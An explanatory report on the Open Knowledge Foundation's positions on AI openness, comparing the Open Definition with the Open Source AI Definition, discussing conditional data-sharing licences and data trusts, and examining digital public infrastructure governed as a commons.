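# The Open Knowledge Foundation on AI, Public-Interest Data and Digital Public Infrastructure

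## The foundation, its definition of openness, and what counts as open AI

The Open Knowledge Foundation (OKFN) is an international non-profit organisation that works to make knowledge, especially data, free for anyone to use. Rufus Pollock founded it in Cambridge, England, in May 2004. Its two best-known products are the Open Definition, a written test of whether data or content is open, and CKAN, the software behind many government data portals. In recent years, its work has increasingly dealt with artificial intelligence. AI companies train their models on material that other people gave away. Under its chief executive, Renata Ávila, OKFN has come to argue that unconditional openness now helps companies extract value from shared material, and that the people who share should set the rules for sharing.

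Open data is data that anyone may access, use, change and share for any purpose. It usually rests on an open licence, which is the rights holder's advance permission to everyone. *Open Definition 2.0 released*, from Communia, a European association that campaigns for the public domain, lists three Creative Commons instruments that meet OKFN's definition: CC BY, which requires credit; CC BY-SA, which also requires adaptations to carry the same licence (a "share-alike" condition); and CC0, which waives the rights altogether. A common definition is useful because much of the value of open data comes from combining datasets, as the Open Data Handbook explains in *Open definition*. If a city publishes its bus stops on one set of terms and the statistics office publishes the census on conflicting terms, nobody can legally merge the two.

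Open data can be part of a digital commons, a set of online resources that a community maintains and governs under rules meant to keep them shared. Wikipedia is the usual example. The Digital Public Goods Alliance (DPGA), whose members include the governments of Brazil and Uruguay, maintains a standard for open software, data, content and AI models. It recognises those that meet the standard as digital public goods.

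CKAN began in 2006. Irina Bolychevsky led the project from 2011 to 2014 and now sits on OKFN's board. She told Lucas Pretti (2026), in the interview *Irina Bolychevsky*, that Pollock had wanted a registry for open data and had applied the habits of free software to it. She ran the relaunch of the British portal data.gov.uk and the move of the American data.gov to CKAN. The software now runs more than 1,000 portals in over 60 countries. It also funded much of the foundation's early growth, from 12 people to more than 50 by the mid-2010s.

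OKFN works through a loose network of chapters. Its technical lead told Little and Tsika, in *How can many perspectives share one voice in the Open Knowledge Foundation?*, that more than a dozen chapters are active and that they are organisations in their own right. The Brazilian chapter runs Querido Diário, a tool that collects hard-to-access municipal gazettes and turns them into structured data. Querido Diário was Brazil's first digital public good.

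Ávila, a human rights and technology lawyer from Guatemala, took over as chief executive in 2021. *Renata Avila* (2025), her speaker's page for the OFA Symposium, a research conference on open technology, lists a past fellowship at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, a seat on a United Nations working group on data governance, and an affiliation with the Center for Internet and Society at CNRS, the French national research organisation. She specialises in intellectual property and trade policy, and has criticised digital trade agreements for entrenching monopolies. OKFN's recent attention to who profits from openness fits that background.

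### What the Open Definition requires

OKFN circulated a first draft of the Open Definition in August 2005 and released version 1.0 in July 2006. Its *History* page dates the current version, 2.1, to November 2015. The Open Definition adapts the Open Source Definition, its equivalent for software.

*Open Definition 2.1* opens with a one-sentence test: knowledge counts as open when everyone may freely "access, use, modify, and share it". The only conditions a publisher may attach are ones that protect provenance and openness. The full text then applies to a "work", which means whatever item of knowledge one party hands to another. A work has to meet four requirements:

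- It is in the public domain or under an open licence, and no further terms, such as terms of use or patents, contradict that status.
- The publisher provides the whole of it for no more than a reasonable one-time copying cost, and should offer it as a free download.
- A computer can readily process it, and users can easily reach and change its individual elements.
- Its format carries no restrictions on use, and at least one free or open-source program can fully process it.

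An open licence must irrevocably let people use the work, redistribute it (including for money), modify it and distribute the result, separate any part, and bundle it with other works. It must not discriminate against any person or group, exclude any purpose or field of activity, require a fee, or make later recipients agree to extra terms.

The licence may still impose seven kinds of condition. It may require credit, a new name or a note of changes on modified versions, share-alike terms, and the preservation of copyright notices. It may require distributors to supply the form of the work best suited to modification, and it may forbid technical locks. It may also require modifiers to grant the public permissions such as patent licences, and withdraw permission from anyone who sues other users for exercising rights the licence grants.

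The definition of openness works well for a spreadsheet or a photograph, but it is harder to apply to an AI model because a model has several parts. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output. The code prepares the data, trains the model and runs it. The training data is the text, images or records the model learned from. A developer can publish any one of these and keep the others private, and most developers who call their models open publish the weights. The industry calls such a model "open weights".

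The Open Definition does not specify how much of an AI system a developer must release. The publisher must provide the work "as a whole", but the work is whatever the publisher releases, so a developer who releases only a model's weights meets this requirement. The clause on the preferred form for modification doesn't change this, because it only describes something a licence *may* require. This matters a good deal for models, though hardly at all for datasets, where the published table is normally also what people would edit. Anyone can alter the numbers in a weights file, but nobody can tell from the file what the model learned from or whose work it was.

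### The Open Source AI Definition and the fight over training data

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the American non-profit that maintains the Open Source Definition, released version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) in late October 2024. Under this definition, users of an open source AI system must be free to use, study, modify and share it for any purpose. To exercise those freedoms, they need the "preferred form" for modifying the system, which for machine learning has three components.

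*Data information* is a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It covers where all the data came from, including data the developer cannot share, and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. It also lists every dataset that is publicly available or obtainable from a third party, even for a fee, and where to get it. *Code* means the complete source code for processing the data and for training and running the system, under an OSI-approved licence. *Parameters* means the weights and similar settings, under OSI-approved "terms". OSI chose "terms" instead of "licence" because it is not yet clear whether copyright covers weights.

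The same requirements apply if a developer releases only a model or only weights. To call weights "Open Source weights", the developer must also release the data information and the code used to produce them.

A developer may therefore withhold some training data, and this became the main point of dispute. In its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, OSI argued that training data is not source code, because people do not write a model's behaviour line by line and those who adapt a trained model do not necessarily go back to the original data. It added that some data, such as medical records, cannot lawfully be shared, and that the law often permits a developer to train on material that it may not republish. Public-domain status and fair use also vary between countries, so a developer may feel safe using a text at home but be unable to promise that others can safely use it elsewhere. OSI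 concluded that requiring all the data would confine open source AI to a tiny niche, while proprietary developers continued to train on everything else.

In its answers, OSI sorts training data into four classes. Developers must share open data, state where to find public data and data for sale, and describe unshareable data in enough detail that a hospital, for example, could assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. The duty to share open data appears in these answers, but the definition itself requires only a listing, so a developer who reads the definition alone could miss that duty.

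The best-known rebuttal came from the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, Bradley Kühn (2024) objected that without the training sets the public cannot reproduce the scientific process behind these systems. He blamed OSI's method of ruling out as pointless any definition that no existing system could meet, which he said gave weight to companies that stood to gain from the label. He also asked where the novelists, painters and musicians whose work fills the training sets had been. Kühn did not insist on fully free data. He thought a good answer might take a decade, and wanted OSI to reissue the text as recommendations in the meantime.

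OSI's own report on the process supports part of this criticism. Its board required that the definition come with positive examples of existing systems. Volunteers then voted on which components a user needs in order to study and modify four systems, and training datasets landed in the "maybe required" group. OSI set the cutoff just above that group, by its own account arbitrarily, and tested whether the resulting rule would admit Pythia, a research model whose dataset faced a legal challenge, while excluding Meta's Llama and xAI's Grok. OSI was thus fitting the rule to known cases, much as Kühn described. The evidence for capture by industry is weaker. Two Meta employees sat in the working group on Llama 2, but Llama 2 failed, as did Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, most of them from research groups. OSI had planned to finish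 in 2025 but hurried because partners warned that European regulators would write a definition first.

OSPO Alliance (2025), a network for people who manage open source in organisations, collected several other critics' views in a set of slides. The Free Software Foundation would call an application trained on private medical data nonfree, while allowing that its use might be ethically excusable. Others made the opposite complaint, that OSAID requires too much, since developers have made thousands of derivatives of Llama without its training code and no leading commercial release meets the definition.

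*The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024), published by Open Future, is the most useful analysis for understanding where OKFN might stand, because it takes the open data movement's view seriously. Open Future is a European think tank, and Ávila sits on its board. Alek Tarkowski and Paul Keller, who wrote the analysis, accepted that OSI's choice suits developers, who cannot train large models on openly licensed material alone. But for people who work on open data, openness of data is a goal in itself, and labeling a model "open" when its data is closed looks like openwashing, or calling something open when it is not. In response to OSI's point about source code, Tarkowski and Keller argued that "open source" can only apply to AI by analogy, and that training data is the closest thing a model has to source code. They would have preferred tiers, with the term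 "open source" reserved for systems that include open data.

OSAID has probably not reduced openwashing. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, told FOSS Force (2025) a year after the release that the problem persisted and that most AI vendors, especially Meta, had not accepted OSI as an authority. Open Future had interpreted Meta's public disagreement as a sign that the definition was exerting pressure. Perens's view seems more convincing because he had seen a year of vendors' behaviour, but it gives no reason to think that Meta would have accepted a stricter definition.

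Governments have since moved towards defining AI openness in tiers. On 29 May 2026, digital ministers of the G7 (2026) approved a *Vision on AI Openness* in Paris after a three-month partnership with OSI. As the Open Source Initiative (2026) summarised it, a model is "Weights Available" if its weights come under a proprietary licence and "Open Weights" if they come under an open source licence. "Open Source AI" broadly follows OSAID, but developers may withhold training data only where publishing it is legally or technically impossible. "Open Source AI with Open Data" covers systems whose developers release everything under open source licences, including the full training data. This gave the critics of 2024 the separate name they wanted for models with open data, though OSI still uses "open source" for systems that withhold data on the permitted grounds.

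### Three models, two tests

The difference between OKFN's test and OSI's is clearest when both are applied to the same models. Suppose a developer releases a model's weights under a licence such as CC BY, and publishes either no other material, data information, or the complete training data.

| What the developer publishes | Open Definition 2.1 | OSAID 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | The weights pass | Fails: no data information and no code |
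| Weights and data information | The weights pass, and so does the description if openly licensed; the data is not open | Fails without the code; passes with it |
| Weights and all training data | The weights pass; the data passes only if all of it is openly licensed or in the public domain | Passes if the developer adds the code and describes the data |

OKFN's definition is the older one and in spirit the more demanding about data, yet it oddly accepts a weights-only model because it treats the weights as a standalone work. A stricter reader could object that a person cannot meaningfully modify the "individual elements" of a weights file, and the wording allows that reading. Many real models would fail on simpler grounds. Meta's Llama licence, for example, restricts reuse, while the Open Definition allows no limits on the purpose of use.

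With data information added, the two tests part company the other way. Once the code is public too, OSI counts the whole system as open source, while by OKFN's test the dataset remains closed, however good its description. (If the developer is holding back data it could lawfully share, OSI's answers to questions count against it, though the definition's wording does not.)

OSAID and the Open Definition can give different results even when all the training data is published. Most large training sets contain web pages whose authors never licensed them. Publishing such a dataset does not make it open data, because the publisher has no right to grant the necessary permissions. A system trained on it can still qualify under OSAID. Under the Open Definition, the weights can qualify as open but the data cannot, and the definition has no rule for deciding whether the model as a whole is open.

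### Where OKFN stands

Before OSI had finished its own definition, OKFN saw that the Open Definition needed work. In *Updating the Open Definition to meet the challenges of today*, published in March 2023, OKFN listed AI products that their makers called open among the new ambiguities, along with vaccine patents and blockchain. It promised to reactivate the council of experts that had overseen the definition.

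The first workshop took place a week later at MozFest, the Mozilla Foundation's festival. OKFN's account, *Debriefing the Open Definition workshop at MozFest* (2023), describes complaints about misuse of the word "open" and calls for a way to report it. Participants also argued over the phrase "for any purpose", and some pointed to Responsible AI Licences, which forbid certain uses. If OKFN dropped the phrase, which is central to its definition, it would also break with OSAID, whose first freedom is use for any purpose. A second workshop followed in Singapore that August. OKFN's invitation, *Calling South Asian communities involved with open knowledge* (2023), proposed to question every sentence of version 2.1 in light of issues including AI, data extractivism and digital colonialism.

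There is then little public record of the work until 18 November 2025, when Ávila was scheduled to present a proposal for version 3 at the OFA Symposium. The abstract, *A process for Open Definition v3* (2025), gives the rise of AI, the consolidation of cloud power and the politicisation of technology as reasons for the update. The new version would cover "a range of sociotechnical systems", with AI as a major focus, and would resist openwashing. OKFN was still seeking to relaunch the council, more than two and a half years after promising to do so soon.

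The revision seems not to have moved beyond the 2025 proposal, which set out a plan for a process. No draft of version 3 appears to have come out since. The definition's website still listed 2.1 as the latest version in July 2026, and the page for the *Open Definition Development* text still had essentially the same wording in August.

OKFN appears to have taken no formal position on OSAID. The nearest thing is a session on applying OSAID in practice, planned with OSI, Creative Commons and the DPGA's standards team. *Attribution, Commons and Open Source AI* (2026) announces it for the DPGA's annual meeting in Paris on 18 November 2026. The topics included licensing, privacy, compliance and how to verify it, and whether it "actually helps" to distinguish open weights from open source AI. OSAID depends on that distinction, and the G7 had adopted the distinction six months before. The question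 may signal doubt at OKFN, or it may equally be meant to start a discussion. OKFN said only that such matters keep coming up in its own projects, including its AI Learning Labs.

OKFN has treated the G7 text the same way. In its newsletter *A shift in how knowledge is shared* (2026), it said it was at the Paris Peace Forum asking what the *Vision* means in practice, but it did not judge the labels. OSI's definition is not settled either. In October 2026, OSI held the first of a series of meetings, the *Open Source AI Salon* (2026), to examine the definition's effects and shape how people apply it.

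### Open components and concentrated computing power

One objection applies to both definitions, however they are revised. Paris, Moon and Guo (2025), in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, point out that the benefits of open source software do not carry over fully to AI, because developing a highly capable model takes resources that only a few actors have. Publishing the code and know-how does not spread the capability or ensure that anyone else can reproduce the model. On this view, a model could fully meet OSAID with little change in who holds power over AI.

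The objection applies more strongly to training a large model from scratch than to using or adapting one. Paris and colleagues themselves note that someone who can download a model gains autonomy and privacy that access through a company's servers does not guarantee. The thousands of Llama derivatives also show how much people can do with weights alone, although all of them start from a model that Meta chose to train and release on its own terms.

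OKFN does not seem to have answered the argument directly. Its version 3 proposal comes closest. It lists the consolidation of cloud power as a reason for the revision and calls for openness to serve the public interest where "power, access, and control are increasingly contested". OKFN thus acknowledges the problem but does not explain what a definition could do about it. A university with a licence to retrain a model still needs the processors to do so.

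## Data commons and conditional sharing

AI companies need data as well as processors, and the people who produce data have some say over the terms on which they share it. OKFN has therefore been moving from open data towards data commons.

A data commons consists of shared data, the community that makes it, and the rules that community uses to govern it. Open data is defined by whether anyone may use it, but a data commons also raises the questions of who decides how others use the data and who benefits. According to Open Future's *Data Commons Primer* (2022), a data commons needs rules on access, democratic oversight by a trusted community, and a clear public purpose.

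*Towards a Sustainable Data Commons Ecosystem* (Méndez de Andés and Sonmez, 2026) describes the Science of the Seas project in India, in which fishing communities decide how much detail to reveal about their fishing grounds and may blur or withhold the locations. An open licence on the full map would give the exact locations to everyone, including competing boats.

### Why OKFN wants conditions on sharing

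OKFN begins its argument with the claim that AI companies take shared work and give little back. In its account of a panel at CPDP.ai, a data protection conference, it cites MegaFace, a dataset of 3 million Creative Commons photographs from Flickr that developers later used to train facial recognition systems. According to *The DPG Defence Playbook* (Gimpel and Ayodeji, 2026), a guide for the DPGA, crawlers raise open projects' bandwidth bills, and AI summaries answer readers' questions elsewhere, so fewer people visit the projects' sites. This hurts projects whose funding depends on visitors.

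Since 2020, Open Future has used the term "paradox of open" for the underlying problem that an open licence gives everyone the same permission, but only some can profit from it. *noodl An experiment in equitable data licensing* (Tarkowski, 2026) applies this to African languages. A company with processors, capital and other datasets can turn openly licensed recordings into a product before a local laboratory has built anything, and then crowd the laboratory out of its own market. *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means for the Future* (Chandrasekhar and Ávila, 2026) calls it "commonswashing" when closed AI systems absorb open resources from the Global South.

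OKFN also claims that contributors respond by withdrawing. Its paper *From Open Data to Sustainable Data Commons* describes many as "no longer willing to share unconditionally" after seeing others use their work for purposes they oppose. The evidence for this claim is thinner. Some graphic designers told Méndez de Andés and Sonmez that they had taken their work off Instagram to keep Meta from mining it, but many others need to stay visible to clients. *Consent in Crisis*, an audit of the websites behind AI training sets, refers in its subtitle to the "rapid decline" of the AI data commons. But a website that blocks AI crawlers may still publish everything for human readers, so a fall in consent to AI training is not necessarily a fall in sharing.

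OKFN concludes from these two claims that people need a way to share on conditions. One could accept this conclusion without the second claim, since a community may deserve a say over its data even if it would have kept sharing without conditions. But OKFN's promise that conditions will increase the amount of shared data depends on the second claim.

### The Sharing Shift and its proposed licence

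The Sharing Shift is a joint effort by OKFN and the Centre for Internet and Society at CNRS, which have worked together since at least 2024. According to Open Knowledge Foundation's *The Sharing Shift*, it aims to give people who share "meaningful power over how their contributions are used", with boundaries they can enforce across platforms and countries. The partners work on licences, governance models, metadata and code, and want to combine these with strategic litigation (lawsuits chosen to set a precedent).

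The Open Knowledge Foundation (OKFN) plans legal tools for conditional sharing, a collective management system based on data trusts, and software that includes an icon generator to display the terms. Communities would also get mechanisms for sharing revenue. OKFN intends to rewrite its own Open Data Commons licences, which include the share-alike licence OpenStreetMap uses.

The most developed proposal has a confusingly similar name. *Open Data Commons Licences (ODCL)*, by Yaniv Benhamou of the University of Geneva and Mélanie Dulong de Rosnay, who directs the CNRS centre, sets out a template that lets the people who supply data choose from standard terms, instead of accepting terms written by a platform, as users normally do. Icons display the chosen terms, much as they do for Creative Commons licences. The template covers copyright, personal data and technical data together because a single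 dataset often contains all three.

According to the Open Knowledge Foundation, anyone who uses data under the licence has to make four promises:

- Share-alike: they keep the data circulating in the commons on the same terms.
- Privacy: they respect privacy law, and so does everyone who uses the data after them.
- Erasure: people can have their personal data removed, at every later use too.
- Sustainability: they assess the ecological impact of what they plan to do with the data.

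*Legal frictions for the re-use of the open web for AI training* (Chandrasekhar, 2025) lists only the first three as compulsory, so the sustainability promise may have been added and later dropped. Licensors can also choose to require credit or confidentiality, forbid derivatives, limit the data to certain users or uses, and charge a fee that pays for maintaining the dataset.

The licence's share-alike promise is ambitious. Benhamou and Dulong de Rosnay write that the licence could make AI outputs "more or less open" if its conditions pass to them from the training data. In a call summarised in Open Future's *AI and the Commons* (2024), Benhamou argued that a model could inherit the licence in this way. But Chandrasekhar explains in *New licensing initiatives for AI training data* that there is no legal certainty about how share-alike duties carry over from training data to model outputs.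 Erasure also has a practical problem, because a recording can be deleted from a dataset but isn't held in any single place in a trained model.

Few individuals could police such a licence, so the proposal includes a data trust. In an ordinary trust, an owner hands assets to a trustee, who must manage them for the beneficiaries. *AI Data Governance* (Bachelet, 2025) describes a charitable variant that dedicates the assets to a public purpose and takes them off the market. A data trust would negotiate with users on behalf of contributors, monitor what those users do, and enforce the licence. It could also pool several datasets. *Open Licensing and Data Trust for Personal and Non-Personal Data* (Benhamou and Dulong de Rosnay, 2025) takes the idea from the societies that manage copyright collectively, such as those that collect royalties for songwriters because a songwriter cannot listen to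 every radio station.

Nobody seems to have implemented the licence and the trust together. In May 2026, Méndez de Andés and Sonmez described frameworks of this kind as still in the prototyping phase.

### Two studies behind the proposal

*Towards a Sustainable Data Commons Ecosystem* came out of a collaboration between OKFN and IT for Change, an Indian non-profit. Méndez de Andés and Sonmez did the research for OKFN, and The Sharing Shift lists the paper among its publications. But according to its disclaimer, the views are those of the two researchers and not necessarily of the organisations that commissioned or funded the work.

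The researchers interviewed people who share data in local government, science and graphic design. The summary gives a total of 28 interviews, the methods section gives 26 people, and the annex lists 28: 12 in local government, 9 in science and 7 in design. The stated total of 12 countries also looks low compared with the places listed in the annex. The researchers drew partly on their own experience in these fields to choose interviewees, so the study can identify problems but cannot measure how common they are.

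Research institutions, like big technology companies, were taking data without giving back. Small municipalities often ask universities to analyse their data, and the universities then keep the data, methods and tools to themselves. Scientists in poorer countries complained that major research institutions use their data without fair credit. Among the designers, Visualizing Palestine, which turns data on the conflict into graphics, demanded public access to accurate figures, while others wanted to hide their own work from AI companies. Both positions make sense given who holds the data and who needs it.

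From this, Méndez de Andés and Sonmez derive twelve collective rights. They include a right to the tools for interpreting public data, a right to use low-tech methods, and a right to govern data through institutions such as trusts. Three concern AI, under the heading "logarithmic justice", which presumably means algorithmic justice:

- People keep the power to decide. AI may help organise a public consultation but should not replace the collective decision.
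- Communities can build models for their own territory or field, and can get the data to do so. The Argentine group DataGenero, for instance, used court data from Buenos Aires to train AymurAI, a model for analysing gender violence in court cases.
- Institutions and communities can combine relevant public data until they have enough to train a model.

The last of these could conflict with the right to withhold detail, also on the list, and the researchers do not explain how to resolve this. They also usually do not say who would have to honour each right. The list is more useful as a statement of aims than as a draft for legislators.

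Chandrasekhar, a researcher at the CNRS centre who also supports OKFN's work on licences, examined the legal side of the subject in inno³'s *Legal frictions for data openness* (2025). She compiled 41 ongoing disputes over copyright and data protection in AI training, from places including the United States, Europe, India, Brazil and China. She also interviewed AI researchers and practitioners in Europe and North America, held a workshop that also drew people from sub-Saharan Africa, and compared open licences with newer alternatives. OKFN and inno³ supported the project.

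Her main finding is that the law treats data flows as traceable, stable and contained, while training mixes data from so many places that its origin becomes hard to establish. This is a problem for any licence whose conditions are supposed to follow the data. Chandrasekhar also argues that making training datasets legally and technically open is not enough, because well-resourced companies can then extract the data without contributing anything meaningful in return, as data.europa.eu's *Navigating legal challenges in AI training* summarises it. She wants openness to include respect for communities' wishes about their data and limits on dominant companies.

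On this view, some friction is useful because it makes companies deal with the people whose data they want. But friction also drives users away. The Allen Institute for AI released its Dolma dataset under a licence that required users to report on the impact of their derivatives. Chandrasekhar notes that the institute later switched to a more permissive licence after pushback from the community. The list of 41 disputes shows where the conflicts are, but it can't be used to predict which side courts will favour.

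### One speech dataset under three licences

Suppose speakers of a language record several hundred hours of speech and publish it. What they can control depends on the licence.

| Licence | Who may train on the recordings | What the community can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution (CC BY) | Anyone, including for profit | Credit when someone republishes the recordings; a duty to credit them in a model is uncertain |
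| Share-alike (CC BY-SA) | Anyone, including for profit | Credit, and the same licence on any adapted dataset that someone publishes; a duty to open the model is uncertain |
| Proposed licence with a trust | Anyone who accepts the promises, or only the users the community selects | The promises, any limits on use and any fee, with the trust acting against users who agreed to the terms |

Under CC BY, a large company can train a commercial voice assistant on the recordings and owe the speakers attribution at most. CC BY-SA helps if the company publishes a corrected version of the dataset, but does little if the company keeps its corrections private and sells access to the finished model.

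With the proposed licence, the speakers could instruct their trust to give universities free access and charge companies. The trust could refuse access to a company that would not sign the licence, and sue one that broke its terms. It would have a much weaker legal claim against someone who obtained a copy elsewhere without agreeing to those terms.

The DhoNam dataset contains speech in Dholuo, a Kenyan language with about 5 million speakers. Its creators used workshops to choose the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL), which Okorie and Omino (2025) designed for African datasets. NOODL is simpler than the proposed licence. Users in developing countries get ordinary attribution and share-alike terms. Users in high-income countries must first provide a benefit that the dataset's provider specifies, such as money, computing access or training.

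Tarkowski is sympathetic to the experiment but acknowledges its limits. DhoNam was still its only significant application in April 2026, and it is unclear what a community could do about a company that ignored the terms. Under the World Bank's income categories, Chinese AI companies are also exempt from the duty to share benefits. Lelapa, an African research laboratory, preferred to distinguish Africa from everywhere else, so it wrote its own licence, Esethu.

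### Whether conditional sharing is still open

Charging companies a fee or limiting use to a list of approved users clearly violates the Open Definition, which bars fees and discrimination. Even the basic version of the proposed licence would probably not meet the definition. Promises about privacy and ecological impact are not among the conditions it permits, and a duty to erase data on request is hard to reconcile with its requirement that permission be irrevocable.

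Creative Commons' *Why Digital Public Goods, including AI, Should Depend on Open Data* (2025) explains that the DPGA now recognises datasets and content collections as digital public goods only if they have open licences, so a community that adds conditions to its data may lose that status for it. Molly White, who writes the newsletter *Citation Needed*, argues more broadly that creators who respond to AI with restrictive licences and paywalls risk destroying the commons they set out to build.

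Gimpel and Ayodeji tested the available defences against the Open Definition and the DPGA's standard. They sorted 27 mechanisms into six layers, from public policy down to changes in the data itself. Counting their ratings gives this result:

| Layer | Examples | Acceptable | Grey area | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Macro environment | Public funding, taxes, new licences | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2. Legal and economic gates | Paywalls, paid access, terms of service | 0 | 1 | 5 |
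| 3. Public governance | Robots.txt, preference signals, attribution standards | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Network and infrastructure | Blocking bots, limiting requests | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 5. Client verification | CAPTCHAs, scrambled page code | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 6. Data integrity | Poisoned data, planted false entries | 0 | 0 | 2 |

NOODL fails. Benhamou and Dulong de Rosnay hope to ensure that models trained on open data are open too, but licences that require this fall in the grey area. Four of the failing mechanisms become acceptable if the same data stays freely available elsewhere. For example, Wikimedia Enterprise sells companies a fast, structured feed of Wikipedia, while the content remains free.

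Gimpel and Ayodeji conclude that compliance declines from the first three layers to the last three. Their ratings support this only loosely, since eight of the eleven failures are in layers 1 and 2. Only four mechanisms pass outright: public funding for open data as critical digital infrastructure, which OKFN and the Wikimedia Foundation have proposed; robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should leave alone; machine-readable statements of preference; and standards for crediting sources. On their own, robots.txt and preference statements only express preferences that a crawler can ignore. Most of the protections that fit comfortably with openness therefore cannot stop a determined company.

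Tarkowski defends conditional licences by pointing out that the Creative Commons range has always included licences that forbid commercial use or derivatives. This is a weak defence, because those licences also fail the Open Definition. He is more persuasive when he argues that identical terms produce unequal results if only one side has the computing power to exploit them. Gimpel and Ayodeji quote Melissa Omino, who co-created NOODL, calling conditional licences "a more honest version" of openness. They partly agree with her, describing the current framework as no longer sufficient for machine use on this scale.

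Opinion is shifting at Creative Commons too. It helped the DPGA tighten its rule on datasets, but a year later it published *How to Keep the Internet Human* (2026), in which a former open-licensing advocate admits that the movement had undervalued boundaries around reuse. The DPGA has not changed its rule. In *Navigating the Paradox of Open*, Gimpel (2026) promises better guidance but keeps to the existing standard.

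It would be clearer to admit that these licences are not open in the established sense and defend them on their merits. Conditional sharing expands what people can use when a dataset would otherwise stay private, but reduces it when the makers would have released the dataset openly. OKFN's case depends on the first situation being common, which it has not yet shown.

### Where the law already permits training

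A licence gives permission with conditions. If the law already allows someone to copy a work for training, that person does not need the permission and can disregard the conditions. European Union law lets research organisations mine works they can lawfully access. Others may do so unless the rights holder has expressly opted out. In the United States, whether training requires permission depends on fair use, which courts assess case by case.

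Dulong de Rosnay, one of the proposed licence's designers, earlier argued for fewer restrictions on text and data mining. In *The legal and policy framework for scientific data sharing, mining and reuse* (2017), she described it as part of a right to read that "should not require additional permission nor licensing". She was writing about science, and one can consistently want freedom for scientists and conditions for AI companies. But scientific and commercial uses are hard to separate. For example, research institutions and companies both helped to create MegaFace.

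Opting out is the most direct reply in Europe. Once a community has validly reserved its rights, a commercial developer needs a licence again, and the community can set terms. Bachelet sees making opt-outs effective as a task for data trusts. But an opt-out does not bind research organisations that rely on their own copyright exception, and it affects developers the commons movement wants to help. Open Future's *Copyright challenges in open source AI development in the European Union* (2026) examines the experience of public and open source developers, who face significant legal liability if they do not respect machine-readable opt-outs. A large company can probably bear that risk more easily.

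A trust can also require users to sign a contract before they get the files. The contract binds whoever signs it even where copyright would not, although EU law overrides terms that forbid data mining by research organisations. This gives the community real leverage, but it restricts access in a way that the Open Definition is meant to prevent. Speech data has a further protection that a collection of old folk tales would lack, because a recording of an identifiable speaker is personal data and a copyright exception does not override privacy law.

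An essay in Bot Populi, an online magazine, acknowledges that licences alone are not enough. AI companies have ignored licence terms before, and conditions attached to a dataset may not carry over to a model trained on it. The essay raises the possibility of a levy on AI companies to pay for libraries, archives and local stewardship of cultural resources. A levy would apply whether or not a company needed a licence, but communities would depend on a government to impose it.

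## Concentrated power and digital infrastructure governed as a commons

A government that imposed such a levy might be taxing the same companies that run its own services. Renata Ávila calls this kind of dependence digital colonialism, and has written about it since 2013, according to her biography for re:publica, a Berlin conference on digital society. The term generally means that companies and governments in a few powerful countries control the digital systems and data of other countries, whose people have little say in how those systems work. Ávila named digital sovereignty as the alternative in the title of an essay for the human rights journal *Sur*, "Digital Sovereignty or Digital Colonialism?"

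### How countries become dependent

In *Governing Digital Public Infrastructure as a Commons*, Ávila, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2024) trace much of the problem to the contracts under which companies build government platforms. The supplier treats its software as a trade secret and binds the government with non-disclosure agreements and confidentiality clauses. Such platforms have leaked data, discriminated against some users, cost too much and been poorly suited to local conditions. Secrecy has left most of these faults unresolved, even where the public could scrutinise the purchase. If the supplier is abroad, the people who have to use the system have almost no influence over its design.

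Ávila's criticism of digital trade agreements fits this account. Several of these agreements bar governments from demanding a foreign supplier's source code as a condition of doing business, which removes one way to find out what a system does.

Ávila of OKFN co-wrote the brief with Ramya Chandrasekhar and Mélanie Dulong de Rosnay of the CNRS centre and Andrew Rens of Research ICT Africa, so it is not an OKFN position paper, although OKFN promotes it. She speaks more directly for herself in *Why I am dedicating time to the CSTD Working Group* (2025), a post she signed as chief executive. She warns that the datasets and systems on which highly digitised societies will depend "risk entrenching exclusion, corruption and control" if they are opaque and the public has no real part in them.

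AI makes this dependence worse. A ministry that builds a service on a closed model can't examine the weights or the training data, and the supplier can change or withdraw the model. If Ávila and Chandrasekhar are right about "commonswashing", the ministry may also be paying for a model that a foreign company trained partly on the country's own open archives. Open weights help because nobody can withdraw a copy the ministry already holds, but the ministry still needs the processors to run it.

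### What digital public infrastructure is

Digital public infrastructure (DPI) means shared digital systems on which public services run. Schoemaker and Gates's *Can Digital Commons Offer a Way Forward for a European DPI Agenda?* gives digital identity, payments and data exchange as the core examples. India, which has done most to popularise the idea, treats DPI as open, interoperable technologies for delivering public services, according to AI Now Institute's *Toward Public Digital Infrastructure*. The same text quotes the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman's broader definition, which includes whatever lets people "engage in public and civic life in digital spaces". Wikipedia would count as DPI under Zuckerman's definition but probably not under India's, so the choice of definition affects what OKFN can ask governments to fund.

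The G20 endorsed DPI at its New Delhi summit in 2023 and recognised that it should rest on open standards and open source software. Ávila and her co-authors wrote their brief for the T20, the G20's network of think tanks, during Brazil's presidency the following year. They complained that governments were already building these systems with little discussion of who would govern them. India and a group of influential American philanthropies were leading the effort, and India had signed agreements to share its own systems, known as India Stack, with several countries, including Colombia.

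### Why a commons

Ávila and colleagues distrust purely commercial provision because the benefits of infrastructure spread across a whole economy. A company can bring capital, expertise and a focus on efficiency. But a company that controls the system and charges monopoly prices captures benefits that would otherwise go to everyone, and has less reason to serve people who cannot pay. A state at least starts out aiming at public benefit, but it can be bureaucratic and slow to respond to new technology, and private interests may capture it. Many developing countries also could not build such systems alone.

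Their alternative draws on Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics for her work on how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation water. The ecologist Garrett Hardin had argued in 1968 that herders who share a pasture will each add animals until the grass is gone. Ostrom found many communities that had avoided this for generations by making and enforcing rules. Ávila and her co-authors point to Linux and Wikipedia as evidence that people can also run large digital resources this way.

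The comparison with Linux is limited because people choose to contribute to it, and those who dislike its direction can copy the code and start their own version. A resident who needs an identity number to collect a pension has no such choice. Linux shows that a dispersed group can build and maintain critical software, but it is weaker evidence that such a group can govern a system the state requires people to use.

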